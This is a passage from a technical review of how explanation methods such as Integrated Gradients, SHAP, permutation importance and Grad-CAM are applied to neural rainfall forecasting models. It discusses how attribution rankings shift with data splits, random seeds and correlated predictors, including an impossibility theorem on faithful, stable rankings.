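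A network and a physical model can also share errors. SFNO learned from ERA5, a reanalysis produced partly by a physical model. Where observations are sparse, SFNO may have learned that model's errors, and another physical model could have similar ones. Agreement between SFNO and a physical model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. When they disagree, the error may be in SFNO, in the physical model or in how the researchers matched them, as the tenfold difference in humidity sensitivity shows.

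Many rainfall networks have no physical model against which to check their explanations. A comparison with an adjoint requires a forecast that starts from the full state of the atmosphere, as those of GraphCast and SFNO do. A network that forecasts rain in Bangladesh from daily gauge records uses yesterday's rainfall as an input. Physical weather models do not start from yesterday's rainfall total, so they have no corresponding derivative. Researchers can still test whether an explanation is faithful to such a network, but they have to judge its physical meaning from general knowledge of the weather.

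## Published explanations of rainfall models

A published explanation of a rainfall model may be used to support a claim that the model uses an input, that the input is associated with rainfall, or that it causes rainfall. Without a physical model for comparison, how well the explanation supports any of these claims depends mostly on the data, how they were split and the explanation method.

### MetNet-2 and the winds aloft

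*Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) includes one of the first published explanations of a network that forecasts a whole map of rain from hundreds of inputs. The network, MetNet-2, gives the probability of each rain rate for every square kilometre of a 512 km square, up to twelve hours ahead. Its inputs cover a square four times as wide and include radar, satellite images and 612 variables describing the current atmosphere, taken from the starting state of HRRR, a physical model used operationally in the United States. MetNet-2 forecast rain more accurately than HRRR at lead times up to twelve hours.

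Espeholt and colleagues divided their data, which ran from July 2017 to August 2020, into separate blocks of hours for training, validation and testing, with 12-hour gaps between blocks. The gaps stop one afternoon's storms from appearing in both training and test data. But a large weather system can last for several days, so some test hours may belong to a system that also appears in the training data.

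The forecasts were explained with Integrated Gradients. Averaging the scores over the map, the forecasts and the samples gave one number per input variable at each lead time. The baseline set every input to its minimum value, because the network then forecast almost no chance of rain.

The minimum is a natural baseline for radar, where it means no rain, but an odd one for other inputs. The minimum west–east wind is the strongest easterly in the data and the minimum south–north wind is the strongest northerly, so the baseline combines both with the lowest temperature and pressure at every point. Higgs and colleagues note that attributions can vary greatly with the baseline, but Espeholt and colleagues report results for only this one.

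In MetNet-2, radar and satellite images had high attributions for the first three hours of the forecast and lower ones after that. The attribution to absolute vorticity, a measure of how strongly the air rotates, started small and grew up to twelve hours. It was concentrated near 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up. Espeholt and colleagues connected this with quasi-geostrophic theory, a simplified set of equations for large-scale motion in which rotation high in the atmosphere goes together with rising air below. The rising air prepares the atmosphere for storms rather than triggering rain directly. They concluded that the model "learns to emulate advanced physics principles".

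The growth with lead time is fairly good evidence, because it compares one variable with itself against the same baseline. The size of the vorticity score is harder to interpret, because vorticity can be calculated from the two wind components, which the network also receives, so the division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. The theory also predicts, more specifically, that air usually rises ahead of the region of strongest rotation, but an average over the whole map can't show whether the network forecasts rain there.

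Espeholt and colleagues partly checked the attribution ranking by retraining MetNet-2 with only the top 260, 150 or 100 of the 612 atmospheric variables. Leaving out the lower-ranked variables reduced the network's skill, especially at longer lead times, so a low attribution did not mean that the network could do without a variable. To test the order of the ranking, they would also have needed to retrain with 100 variables chosen at random, or with the bottom 100.

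The attributions support the claim that MetNet-2 uses the inputs they highlight, but only relative to an odd baseline. The retraining supports the claim that the atmospheric variables, as a group, are associated with rainfall. The causal claim about vorticity depends on the theory, and MetNet-2 adds no support for it.

### Rain over Ghana

Kalita and colleagues ranked the inputs to their network by masking them and measuring its accuracy, not by sensitivity. Their main network takes reanalysis fields for 6 pm and forecasts satellite-estimated rain for the 24 hours starting at 6 am the next day. They left out past rain so that the network would have to learn from the other weather variables. The record covers 7,791 days from June 2000 to September 2021, but they kept only 55 for testing and do not explain how they chose them.

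On those 55 days the network's mean absolute error was 3.74 mm, about 4% lower than climatology's 3.90 mm. It detected 26% of cases with more than 10 mm of rain, compared with 2% for climatology.

The highest-ranked input was cos(2π × day of year / 365) × latitude, one of two inputs that encode season and position rather than weather (the other uses the sine). Kalita and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the rainy season in Ghana depends strongly on latitude. It also fits the accuracy figures, because a network that is 4% better than climatology probably gets much of its skill from the date and location.

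But the masking may have exaggerated this result. The two inputs are the coordinates of a point whose angle gives the date and whose distance from the origin gives the latitude. In early July, setting the cosine input to zero moves the point to the origin, which represents the equator, nearly 500 km south of the area being forecast. In early April the cosine is already close to zero, so masking it changes almost nothing. Unless Kalita and colleagues rescaled the inputs first, the score partly measures the latitude error that masking introduces.

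Other high-ranking inputs were near-surface humidity, total water vapour in the column, the west–east wind about 9 km up, and three measures of how readily the air overturns. Kalita and colleagues suggest that the wind reflects the Tropical Easterly Jet, which is part of the West African monsoon.

The exact order of these inputs is uncertain because Kalita and colleagues calculated the scores from only the last 50 of 1,000 sampling rounds. Even if those rounds were independent, the score of an input that was switched on in half of them would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

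This design provides stronger evidence that the model uses its inputs than MetNet-2's attributions do, because it connects the inputs with accuracy. But Kalita and colleagues don't publish the ranking by sensitivity for comparison, so it is unclear how much the distinction matters in practice. They acknowledge that their method reveals little about how the variables affect rainfall.

### Seasonal rain in South America

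In *Exploring Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Explainable AI Methods for Seasonal Precipitation*, Domingos, de Santiago Júnior and colleagues (2025) went further in interpreting their results physically, but with less evidence. They used monthly rainfall and reanalysis data from January 1980 to March 2020 to forecast each season's rain from the season before. Each map has 672 grid points, 2.5 degrees apart. They split the data 80/20 into training and validation and tested only on 2019, so each seasonal result comes from a single season.

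Domingos and colleagues' LSTM had an R² between 0.85 and 0.93 in the four seasons. R² compares the forecast with a single average for the whole map, so any forecast in which the Amazon is wetter than the Atacama Desert will score well. Climatology might also have had a high R², but they did not include it or persistence in the comparison.

The LSTM's autumn and spring forecasts were explained with SHAP values. In autumn, the leading predictors were rain two time steps earlier and the current temperature at a height of about 1.5 km. The largest scores, averaged over forecasts, were for past rain, temperature, latitude and longitude. In spring, past rain again ranked first, followed by latitude, the west–east wind and temperature.

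These results suggest that the network relies heavily on location and recent rain, much as climatology and persistence do. In their discussion, however, Domingos and colleagues name humidity, air temperature and wind as the most relevant variables "across seasons" and say that this agrees with known physical mechanisms. They leave out past rain and location, and they include humidity, which they had not described as a leading predictor for either season.

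Domingos and colleagues write that they removed surface pressure and the temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) because both were highly correlated with other variables. Yet both appear in the SHAP results, where the temperature is one of the two leading predictors in autumn, so it is unclear which inputs the explained network had. They also do not state which version of SHAP or which baseline they used.

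SHAP values can break down a single forecast from any model, including one with random weights. Such a breakdown is therefore not evidence about this network, although the study presents it as a sign that the network makes "interpretable and consistent decisions". At most, the study supports the claim that the network uses past rain and location.

### Two papers on the same four Indian cities

Ghosh and colleagues published their benchmark for Bengaluru, Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai in July 2026. A paper from November 2025 had already presented a ConvLSTM with explanations for the same cities. The two papers cover the same monsoon seasons (1998–2020) and use nearly the same network design and mostly the same explanation methods, but their claims differ greatly. They look like stages of one project, although the later paper does not cite the earlier one.

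| | November 2025 paper | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | ERA5, 0.25° grid | IMDAA, an Indian regional reanalysis, 0.12° grid |
| Split | first 70% of the record for training, then 15% and 15% | 1998–2014, 2015–2017, 2018–2020 |
| Forecast | average rain over the city | rain in every grid cell |
| Rain-rate predictors | convective and large-scale rain rates | excluded as too closely tied to the target |
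| Reference forecasts | none | climatology, persistence and three others |
| Proposed use of the explanations | choosing what to monitor and where | describing the fitted networks |

The data may differ less between the two papers than it appears. Both have 42 grid points for Bengaluru, 36 for Delhi, 9 for Kolkata and 15 for Mumbai, which would be very unlikely on grids of different spacing. The 2025 paper also cites the article that introduced IMDAA as its reference for ERA5.

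The 2025 paper, however, reports much lower forecast errors than the 2026 benchmark. Its typical errors are 0.21 mm per day in Bengaluru, 0.48 in Delhi and 0.52 in Mumbai, while the lowest errors in the benchmark are 5.98, 14.54 and 14.27. A mistake in the units could explain the gap. Ghosh and colleagues multiply the average hourly rain rate by 24 to get a daily total. If the earlier work omitted this step, its errors would be about 5.0, 11.6 and 12.4 mm per day, much closer to the later results. Kolkata doesn't fit this explanation, because its reported error of 1.80 would become 43.

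Units would not affect the order of the predictors within a city, but the order changed too. Both papers ranked predictors by shuffling them:

| City | ConvLSTM, November 2025 | ConvLSTM, July 2026 | LSTM, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | wind speed | wind | wind |
| Delhi | no clear leader | past rain | past rain |
| Kolkata | evaporation | wind | surface pressure |
| Mumbai | convective rain rate | past rain | past rain |

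The results for Bengaluru agree, and those for Mumbai are compatible, since the convective rain rate is part of the rain that has already fallen. In Kolkata, wind went from having only a small effect to ranking first in the same type of network.

The 2025 rankings depend on tiny differences. In Kolkata, shuffling evaporation raised the error by at most 0.006 mm per day, or about 0.3%. The increase was small partly because each day in the seven-day sequence also carried values from up to three earlier days, so shuffling one column left other copies of the same information intact. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by shuffling all seven days of a predictor group together. The effects were much larger, at about 10% of the error for wind in Bengaluru and 25% for past rain in Mumbai (both for the LSTM).

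Both papers used Grad-CAM to map which parts of each city mattered most for forecasts of heavy rain, and these maps also differed. The highlighted area moved from the northern coast to the west and south-west in Mumbai, from the north to the centre in Delhi, and from the north and north-east to the centre in Kolkata. The 2025 paper had recommended using such maps to decide where to add weather stations. In Mumbai, following that advice would have put them in an area that the later map does not highlight. Ghosh and colleagues state that their maps do not identify monitoring priorities.

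### One trained network out of five

The explanations of the two 2026 networks differed in Kolkata, although the networks had similar skill against climatology (0.13 for the LSTM and 0.09 for the ConvLSTM). Shuffling surface pressure raised the LSTM's error by 0.57 mm per day, and shuffling wind raised it by 0.46. For the ConvLSTM, the largest increases were 0.45 for wind and 0.32 for cloud cover. The two networks thus relied on wind to about the same extent and differed mainly in how much they relied on pressure.

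Even these rankings are uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues shuffled each group five times, and the results for wind in the ConvLSTM had a standard deviation of 0.27, twice wind's lead over cloud cover. Another five shuffles with the same network could therefore have ranked cloud cover first.

These standard deviations also leave out the effect of retraining. Ghosh and colleagues explained only one of the five training runs for each design and city, or eight of the forty LSTM and ConvLSTM networks that had past rain as an input. "The LSTM in Kolkata relies most on pressure" therefore describes one of five trained networks, and the predictors might rank differently in the other four.

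Some results agree across the two designs. In all four cities, every explained network depended most on the latest day of input. In Mumbai, past rain ranked first by a wide margin in both designs, and the heavy-rain forecasts of both were most sensitive to the same grid cell. A result that appears in networks with different structures is less likely to be a quirk of one training run.

The importance of past rain also depends on how one removes it. Ghosh and colleagues trained every network both with and without past rain, so it is possible to compare the effect of retraining without it to the effect of shuffling it. The figures are increases in the error for city-average rain, in mm per day:

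| City and network | Past rain shuffled | Network retrained without past rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru, LSTM | about 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Bengaluru, ConvLSTM | about 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Delhi, LSTM | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Delhi, ConvLSTM | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Mumbai, LSTM | 3.60 | 1.46 |
| Mumbai, ConvLSTM | 5.79 | 1.09 |

The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the first column describes one selected network and the second averages five. The ConvLSTM in Delhi used past rain when it was available but did just as well when retrained without it. A retrained network can get similar information from humidity, cloud and wind. Shuffling supports the claim that the fitted network uses past rain. Retraining is a better test of whether past rain adds information to the other predictors, and in Bengaluru past rain added almost none.

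In Delhi, past rain ranked first for both designs, but neither design beat persistence, so the ranking is a poor guide to what controls rain there. On days of high rainfall, the LSTM's forecasts were on average 29 mm too low, while persistence was 10 mm too low. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that training on the logarithm of rainfall may have contributed to the LSTM's low forecasts, since it compresses the differences between large amounts.

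### Judging an explanation by whether it looks right

All of these researchers except Ghosh and colleagues supported their explanations at least partly by pointing out that they make physical sense. Rasiya Koya and Roy did the same when they took high precipitation weights as confirmation that their runoff network had learned hydrology. But almost any result can pass this test. Kalita and colleagues, for example, chose their weather variables largely from earlier research and note that all of these variables reportedly play some role in forming rain, so a physical reason would have been available whichever ones ranked highest.

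The 2025 paper on the Indian cities shows how flexible explanations of a predictor ranking can be. It matched each city's ranking with earlier studies of local rainfall. Evaporation and humidity in Kolkata fitted research on atmospheric moisture there, and wind in Bengaluru fitted the city's short, intense storms. In Delhi most scores were close to zero or slightly negative, so no predictor stood out. The paper interpreted this as a sign that Delhi's rain has many regional causes, but it could equally mean that the network had learned little. If wind had ranked first in Kolkata, as it did for the later ConvLSTM, the monsoon winds from the Bay of Bengal would have explained it equally well.

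A physical explanation can seem convincing even when it contains a mistake. Espeholt and colleagues described the low attribution of the west–east wind high in the atmosphere as expected, but when explaining why, they called this component northward flow.

Stavrou and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *SmaAT-QMix-UNet*, trained a small network to forecast Dutch radar images 30 minutes ahead. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted areas of rain, which they took to mean that the network first captures the overall shape of the rain and then its most intense parts. But rain is the network's only input, and the dataset included only cases where at least half of the target image was rainy, so the maps could hardly avoid highlighting rain. The network's squared error was about half that of persistence, which is much better evidence that it had learned something useful.

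The position of a highlighted area may be misleading too. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) examines gradient maps for a neural forecast of rain around Paris. Such maps are often noisy, and the paper argues that common layers in forecasting networks can be expected to displace the highlighted areas. A bright patch might therefore belong elsewhere on the map, even if it lies on a front.

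A plausible explanation may be only weak evidence that the network and the explanation method are sound. Suppose 90% of explanations look sensible when both are sound, and 80% still do when something is wrong with either. If the chance of a problem was 50% beforehand, a sensible-looking explanation lowers it only to 47%, while one that looks wrong raises it to 67%. These percentages are invented, but the imbalance between the two results is realistic whenever all the predictors are relevant to rain.

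The best argument for checking plausibility is that it can expose gross errors with almost no effort, though it is poor at confirming that a network is sound. The flood networks that Zheng and colleagues tested barely responded to sea level at the drainage outlet, which a coastal engineer would have found suspicious without running a simulator. A plausibility check can't show whether the network or the explanation method is at fault, but comparing the network with untrained copies can help. For rain at the tidal stations around Miami, Zheng and colleagues found that untrained copies gave attributions of no more than 0.15 cm of water level in 90% of cases, so the much larger values for the trained networks came from training.

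Explanations can also help investigate a suspicious result. The errors in the 2025 paper are so small that one might suspect the target day's rain leaked into the inputs. If it had leaked through the convective rain rate, shuffling that predictor should have greatly increased the error in Mumbai, where it was the top predictor. The error rose by only about 1.5%, which makes leakage through that predictor less likely, although another input could have carried the same information.

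Plausible explanations are also useful for suggesting hypotheses. Ghosh and colleagues noticed that past rain was most useful in Mumbai, where the spatial pattern of rain also persists most from one day to the next. They suggest testing this connection in more regions, since four cities that differ in many ways cannot establish it. The vorticity result for MetNet-2 could be tested more directly. If the network has learned the theory, moving the area of strong rotation in the input and adjusting the winds to match should move the forecast rain with it and keep the rain on the same side of that area.

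## Why an explanation can change when the data change

In Kolkata, wind was a minor predictor in the first of the two papers on the Indian cities and the leading one in the second. The papers used different data, splits, forecast quantities and shuffling procedures, so comparing them does not show which difference changed wind's ranking. To find out why an explanation changed, researchers have to alter one part of the calculation at a time.

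### Four sources of change

1. *The cases explained.* The model stays the same, but its scores come from different days. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 mm of rain per unit of humidity and 0.4 mm per unit of wind. If both typically differ from their averages by one unit, humidity has the larger average score. In a season when humidity typically differs by only 0.7 units, its average score falls to 0.35 and wind ranks first.
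2. *The training sample.* The model learns from different days, so it ends up with different weights.
3. *The random seed.* The training days are the same, but training starts from other random weights, takes the days in another order or switches off other neurons along the way (a technique called dropout).
4. *The explainer's sampling.* The model and the cases are the same, but the explanation method draws other random shuffles, subsets or background days.

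A new split changes the training sample, the cases explained and, unless the researchers hold it constant, the random seed. If SHAP takes its background days from the training data, a new split also changes the days each forecast is compared with.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, separated some of these sources using 30 measurements of breast tumours from 569 patients. Many of the measurements overlap, such as a tumour's perimeter and area. They kept one neural network fixed and calculated its SHAP values 20 times, each time with a different set of 50 background patients. Of the 435 pairs of measurements, 47 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Using 200 background patients reduced the number to 18, but comparing 20 separately trained networks gave 380. For models built from decision trees, they found 67 such pairs when only the seed changed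 and 45 when only the training patients changed.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that retraining generally affected explanations more in datasets of fewer than 1,000 people, while the explainer's sampling affected them more in datasets of about 45,000. This is probably because models trained on a large dataset differ less from one another, while a sample of 100 background cases is equally noisy whatever the dataset's size. In one of the large datasets, on loan repayments, two SHAP runs for the same applicant and the same transformer disagreed about the top predictor 43% of the time. The scores barely changed between runs, but they were so close together that small changes reordered them.

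More computing reduces this kind of noise, while some shortcuts only appear to reduce it. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background with a summary made of cluster centres, repeated runs agreed much better. But on the loan data, the scores were about three to eight times further from those calculated with the full training data, because the summary had changed the baseline.

### Two predictors with nearly the same information

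For a linear model, there is an exact formula for the effect of a new training sample. Suppose that rain depends on humidity x₁ and cloud cover x₂, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

The predictors have correlation r, the noise has variance s², and the sample has n independent cases. The same model can be written in terms of the predictors' sum and difference:

y = ½(β₁ + β₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(β₁ − β₂)(x₁ − x₂) + noise

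The sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 2(1 + r), the difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2(1 − r), and the two are uncorrelated. Least squares can therefore estimate their slopes separately. The variance of a fitted slope is s² divided by n times the variance of its predictor, which gives s²/(2n(1 − r)) for the difference. If b₁ and b₂ are the fitted coefficients, b₁ − b₂ is twice that slope and has four times its variance. The same steps apply to the sum, so

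Var(b₁ − b₂) = 2s²/(n(1 − r))
Var(b₁ + b₂) = 2s²/(n(1 + r))

When r is close to 1, humidity and cloud cover rarely differ, so the data contain little information about which matters more. A better method of fitting would not help, because Caraker and colleagues show that the first expression is the lowest variance any unbiased estimate can have when the noise is normally distributed.

In an example with r = 0.95, n = 500 and s = 1, the true coefficients are 0.30 for humidity and 0.25 for cloud cover. The sum of the fitted coefficients has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around its true value of 0.55, so the combined effect is well determined. Their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.28 around a true value of only 0.05. Cloud cover therefore wrongly ranks above humidity in about 43% of samples, and two independent samples give opposite rankings 49% of the time. If the predictors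 were uncorrelated, the ranking would be wrong in 21% of samples.

The forecasts barely change. One sample might give coefficients of 0.42 and 0.13, and another 0.13 and 0.42. Their forecasts differ by 0.29 × (x₁ − x₂), typically about 0.09, while the noise in the rainfall is typically about 1. On average, estimating the two coefficients adds only 2s²/n = 0.004 to a squared error of 1, whatever the correlation, so a test score would not show that the ranking is unreliable.

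SHAP values have the same problem. In a linear model, ranking standardised predictors by average absolute interventional SHAP value gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their coefficients. On a day when x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional SHAP values differ by (1 − r)(b₁ − b₂), which is one-twentieth of the interventional difference when r = 0.95. The conditional values therefore look much steadier from sample to sample, but their order reverses in the same samples as the order of the interventional values.

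Collecting more data reduces the chance of a wrong ranking only slowly. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 43,000 independent cases, or more than 350 monsoon seasons of 122 days.

The calculation assumes independent cases, but different splits of one rainfall record usually overlap. If a record has 625 cases and each random split trains on 500, two training sets share 400 cases on average. Each ranking still has a 43% chance of being wrong, but the rankings from two splits disagree only about 20% of the time. Agreement between overlapping splits therefore makes a ranking look more certain than it is.

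Correlation between successive days also affects the ranking. Suppose the noise has a correlation of u from one day to the next and x₁ − x₂ has a correlation of v, both decaying geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of b₁ − b₂ then grows by a factor of about (1 + uv)/(1 − uv). If u and v are both 0.5, 500 days provide only as much information as 300 independent days, and the chance of a wrong ranking rises to 45%. If the noise is independent from day to day, correlation between successive days' predictors does not increase the variance in this way.

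### Sampling noise and real changes in the weather

An explanation can also change because the weather differs between training periods. El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to weaken the Indian monsoon. Suppose one unit of some wind predictor adds 0.6 mm of rain in El Niño seasons and 0.2 mm in other seasons. A linear model would learn a coefficient of roughly 0.28 from a period with 20% El Niño seasons and roughly 0.36 from a period with 40%. Neither coefficient is a mistake, and more data with the same mix of seasons in each period would not remove the difference.

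The predictors can also change while their relationship with rain stays the same. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If a network responds to the amount of vapour only above a threshold, a warmer climate would have more days above it, and the average score for vapour would rise even though the network had not changed.

A different monsoon regime might also weaken the correlation between two predictors, which would change their conditional SHAP values even if the network stayed the same.

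To distinguish such changes from sampling noise, researchers need to know how much an explanation would vary by chance. In the linear example, with 500 independent cases in each of two periods, the change in b₁ − b₂ between periods has a standard deviation of 0.40, so only a change of about 0.8 or more would stand out. For b₁ + b₂ the standard deviation is 0.064, and a change of 0.13 would be enough. A real change in the combined effect of humidity and cloud cover is therefore much easier to detect than a change in which of them has the larger coefficient.

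Neural networks have no such formula, but researchers can estimate the chance variation by regrouping whole seasons, since days within a season are not independent. If 4 of 17 seasons had an El Niño, they could train networks on those four and on many random sets of four, using several seeds for each. If the random sets often produce an equally unusual explanation, El Niño isn't needed to explain the difference. Even a clear result would depend on only four seasons, which might share something else, such as a new satellite that altered the reanalysis.

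How the data are split affects which changes in an explanation are visible. A random split of days gives every training set nearly the same share of El Niño days, so explanations can agree across many random splits and still be wrong for a decade with a different share. Training on separate periods can reveal this problem, but each period also has its own sampling noise.

### The Rashomon set

In the linear example, test error can't be used to tell which predictor matters more, because swapping the two coefficients raises the true model's expected squared error only from 1 to 1.00025. Both models belong to the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The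 name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Moving an amount t from one coefficient to the other adds 2(1 − r)t² to the expected squared error. With r = 0.95 and a tolerance of 1%, t can be as large as 0.32. The Rashomon set then includes a model that relies almost entirely on humidity, with coefficients of 0.62 for humidity and −0.07 for cloud cover, and another that relies almost entirely on cloud cover, with coefficients of −0.02 and 0.57.

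Some training methods push models towards one end of this range. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by those before it. As Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads explain in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), if the first tree happens to choose humidity over cloud cover, the remaining errors give humidity a slight advantage in the next trees. Over thousands of trees, this can concentrate importance on whichever predictor was chosen first. In their tests, a single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible explanations of all the methods.

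A neural network's explanation seems to depend particularly on its starting weights. Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 classifiers, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout within each set. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally agreed least about which inputs were most important, but the three sources of variation differed less on images. Varying the starting weights also made accuracy vary more, which often left fewer networks close to the best (a smaller Rashomon set). The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

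Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether an explanation matches the relationships in the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested SHAP and a similar method on simulated data with known relationships. Good predictions were necessary for a correct explanation but did not guarantee one. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between predictors was the main cause of errors. Higgs and colleagues warn that when researchers use attributions to choose predictors, the reduced model can stay accurate without reflecting the right mechanism, particularly if the discarded predictors were correlated with the retained ones.

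Wang and colleagues also found that explanations were more often correct when equally accurate models agreed on them. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring if all the models learned from the same data. For example, least squares gives the same coefficients every time it runs on the same 500 cases, but the ranking of humidity and cloud cover still has a 43% chance of being wrong.

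### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues proved that no single ranking can satisfy three reasonable requirements when models disagree in this way. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of predictor j in model f. A ranking of the predictors is

- *faithful* if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), for every model f under consideration;
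- *stable* if it is the same ranking for all of those models;
- *complete* if, for every two predictors, it places exactly one above the other.

**Theorem.** If two models f and g exist such that φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) but φₖ(g) > φⱼ(g), then no ranking is faithful, stable and complete.

**Proof.** Suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it places either j above k or k above j. If it places j above k, stability means that it does so for g as well, but faithfulness to g requires k above j. If it places k above j, the same argument with f gives a contradiction. ∎

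The proof is short because the theorem nearly restates the disagreement, and Caraker and colleagues call its simplicity deliberate. The theorem assumes nothing about how the models work or how the scores are calculated, so it covers saliency, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP. It also doesn't require the models to be accurate. Accuracy matters in practice because, if f were clearly better than g, researchers could discard g and the conflict would disappear.

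The theorem does not show that such a pair of models exists, so Caraker and colleagues add two assumptions. They assume that humidity and cloud cover are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them everywhere leaves all the statistics unchanged, and that the class of models has no built-in preference for either input. Swapping the two inputs' connections in any network that relies more on humidity then produces an equally accurate network that relies more on cloud cover. If the training method also treats the inputs alike and never produces an exact tie, each input has a probability of one half of being the one the network relies on more. Caraker and colleagues describe their argument for ruling out ties as informal.

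Real predictors are rarely interchangeable, so the chance of reversal is rarely exactly one half. With true coefficients of 0.30 and 0.25, it was 43%, and it would be far lower if one predictor clearly mattered more. In a set of loan records, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs despite a correlation of 0.86 between two predictors, because one was about three times as important as the other. Uncorrelated predictors of similar importance can also swap ranks in a small sample.

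Under the theorem, a SHAP ranking can still be faithful and complete for one particular network, but it may not hold for another. To describe a set of models whose rankings differ, researchers have to give up either completeness, by reporting ties, or faithfulness, by choosing an order that is wrong for some of the models.

### Averaging explanations over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training M models independently and averaging their importance scores. If the scores vary between models with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/M. Interchangeable predictors get nearly equal averages, and predictors with truly different average importance become easier to separate. If the difference between two scores has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ over models, reducing the chance of a reversal to 5% takes about

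M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

models. For the perimeter and area of a tumour, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. They observed no reversals with only 50, but this was probably because they drew every average from the same 50 models, and the average of all 50 cannot disagree with itself.

Averaging over models works only if the models are independent. In the boosting study, on simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over separately trained models gave a stability score of about 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the single model with 15,000 trees.

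Averaging over seeds removes only the variation due to seeds. If every model learns from the same record, the variance of the average difference between two predictors is

(variance between records) + (variance between seeds)/M

Suppose, as in the linear example, that both variances are 0.08 and the true difference is 0.05. Averaging 25 models reduces the total variance from 0.16 to 0.083, but the chance of a wrong ranking drops only from 45% to 43%. Training each model on a different part of the record shows some of the remaining uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because all the parts come from the same years.

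Averaging also requires a rule for ties, because two averages are almost never equal. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two predictors by its standard error and treat them as tied if the result is below 1.96. With enough models, this rule will separate almost any two predictors, including a pair whose order would reverse in another record. Researchers who want the ranking to hold beyond one record should therefore include variation between periods in the standard error.

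Another drawback is that the average may not describe any deployed model. If half of the networks rely only on humidity and the other half only on cloud cover, the average gives the two equal importance, although no network uses both. A forecaster who wants to know what will happen if the humidity data fail needs an explanation of the network in use.

The one exception is when the operational forecast is itself the average of M networks. The average of their signed SHAP values is then exactly the SHAP value of that forecast, provided all the calculations use the same background, because the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts model outputs. This equality doesn't hold for averages of absolute values, which Caraker and colleagues use, or for permutation importance.

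When the aim is only to avoid ranking correlated predictors arbitrarily, reporting them as a group takes less computation than averaging over several models. In the linear example, the combined coefficient of humidity and cloud cover from a single model had a standard deviation of 0.05, so averaging would add little.

### Attention and variable-selection weights

The theorem also applies to built-in weights, because φⱼ(f) can be any score. If humidity has a larger variable-selection weight than wind in one network but a smaller one in another, equally accurate network, no ranking of those weights can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

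Such networks are easier to construct for built-in weights than for SHAP values. As the rescaling example showed, two networks can make identical forecasts with their weights swapped, even if the predictors are uncorrelated and the record is unlimited. Training may not produce both, because the starting weights and any penalty on large weights may favour one scale over another, so only retraining can show how often the order changes.

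Caraker and colleagues report preliminary evidence from a language model that they trained five times on film reviews. They compared the attention that neighbouring words received and found that the order changed between runs in 14.5% of word pairs, though a pair counted if even one run differed from the other four. They present this as suggestive and not as an extension of their results on correlated predictors.

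Averaging across networks is harder to justify for built-in weights than for SHAP values. SHAP values for rainfall are all in millimetres, so their average has a clear meaning, but variable-selection weights have no common scale. In the rescaling example, averaging the two networks' weights gives humidity and wind equal weights of 0.5, although humidity contributes far more in both networks.

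## Experiments that change the split or the training run

No one appears to have explained a rainfall network, retrained it on other splits and with other seeds, and published a comparison of the explanations. Ghosh and colleagues came close, but they explained only one of the five training runs for each network. The evidence has to come from related work on the skill of rainfall models, on crop yields, on artificial climate data, and on medical and credit records.

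### Rain in Bangladesh under three splits

Alve and colleagues used 618,650 station-days from 35 stations to forecast whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall the next day. They gave each type of model two sets of inputs. The calendar set contained only the station code, year, month and day. The larger set added recent rain at the station (daily amounts for the past week, totals over 3, 7 and 30 days, and the length of the current dry spell) and the usual rainfall there for the time of year.

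They scored the forecasts by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen wet day a higher chance of rain than a randomly chosen dry day. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The table shows the results for climatology, a random forest (the average of many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data) and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

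| Forecast | Random split | Later years | Later years at new stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| climatology | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| random forest, calendar only | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| random forest, recent rain added | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| logistic regression, calendar only | 0.562 | 0.580 | 0.578 |
| logistic regression, recent rain added | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.873 |

Under the random split, the random forest that had only the station and the date scored higher than every other model. When tested on later years, it did worse than climatology. Climatology's AUC was slightly higher on those years than under the random split, so they were not harder to forecast.

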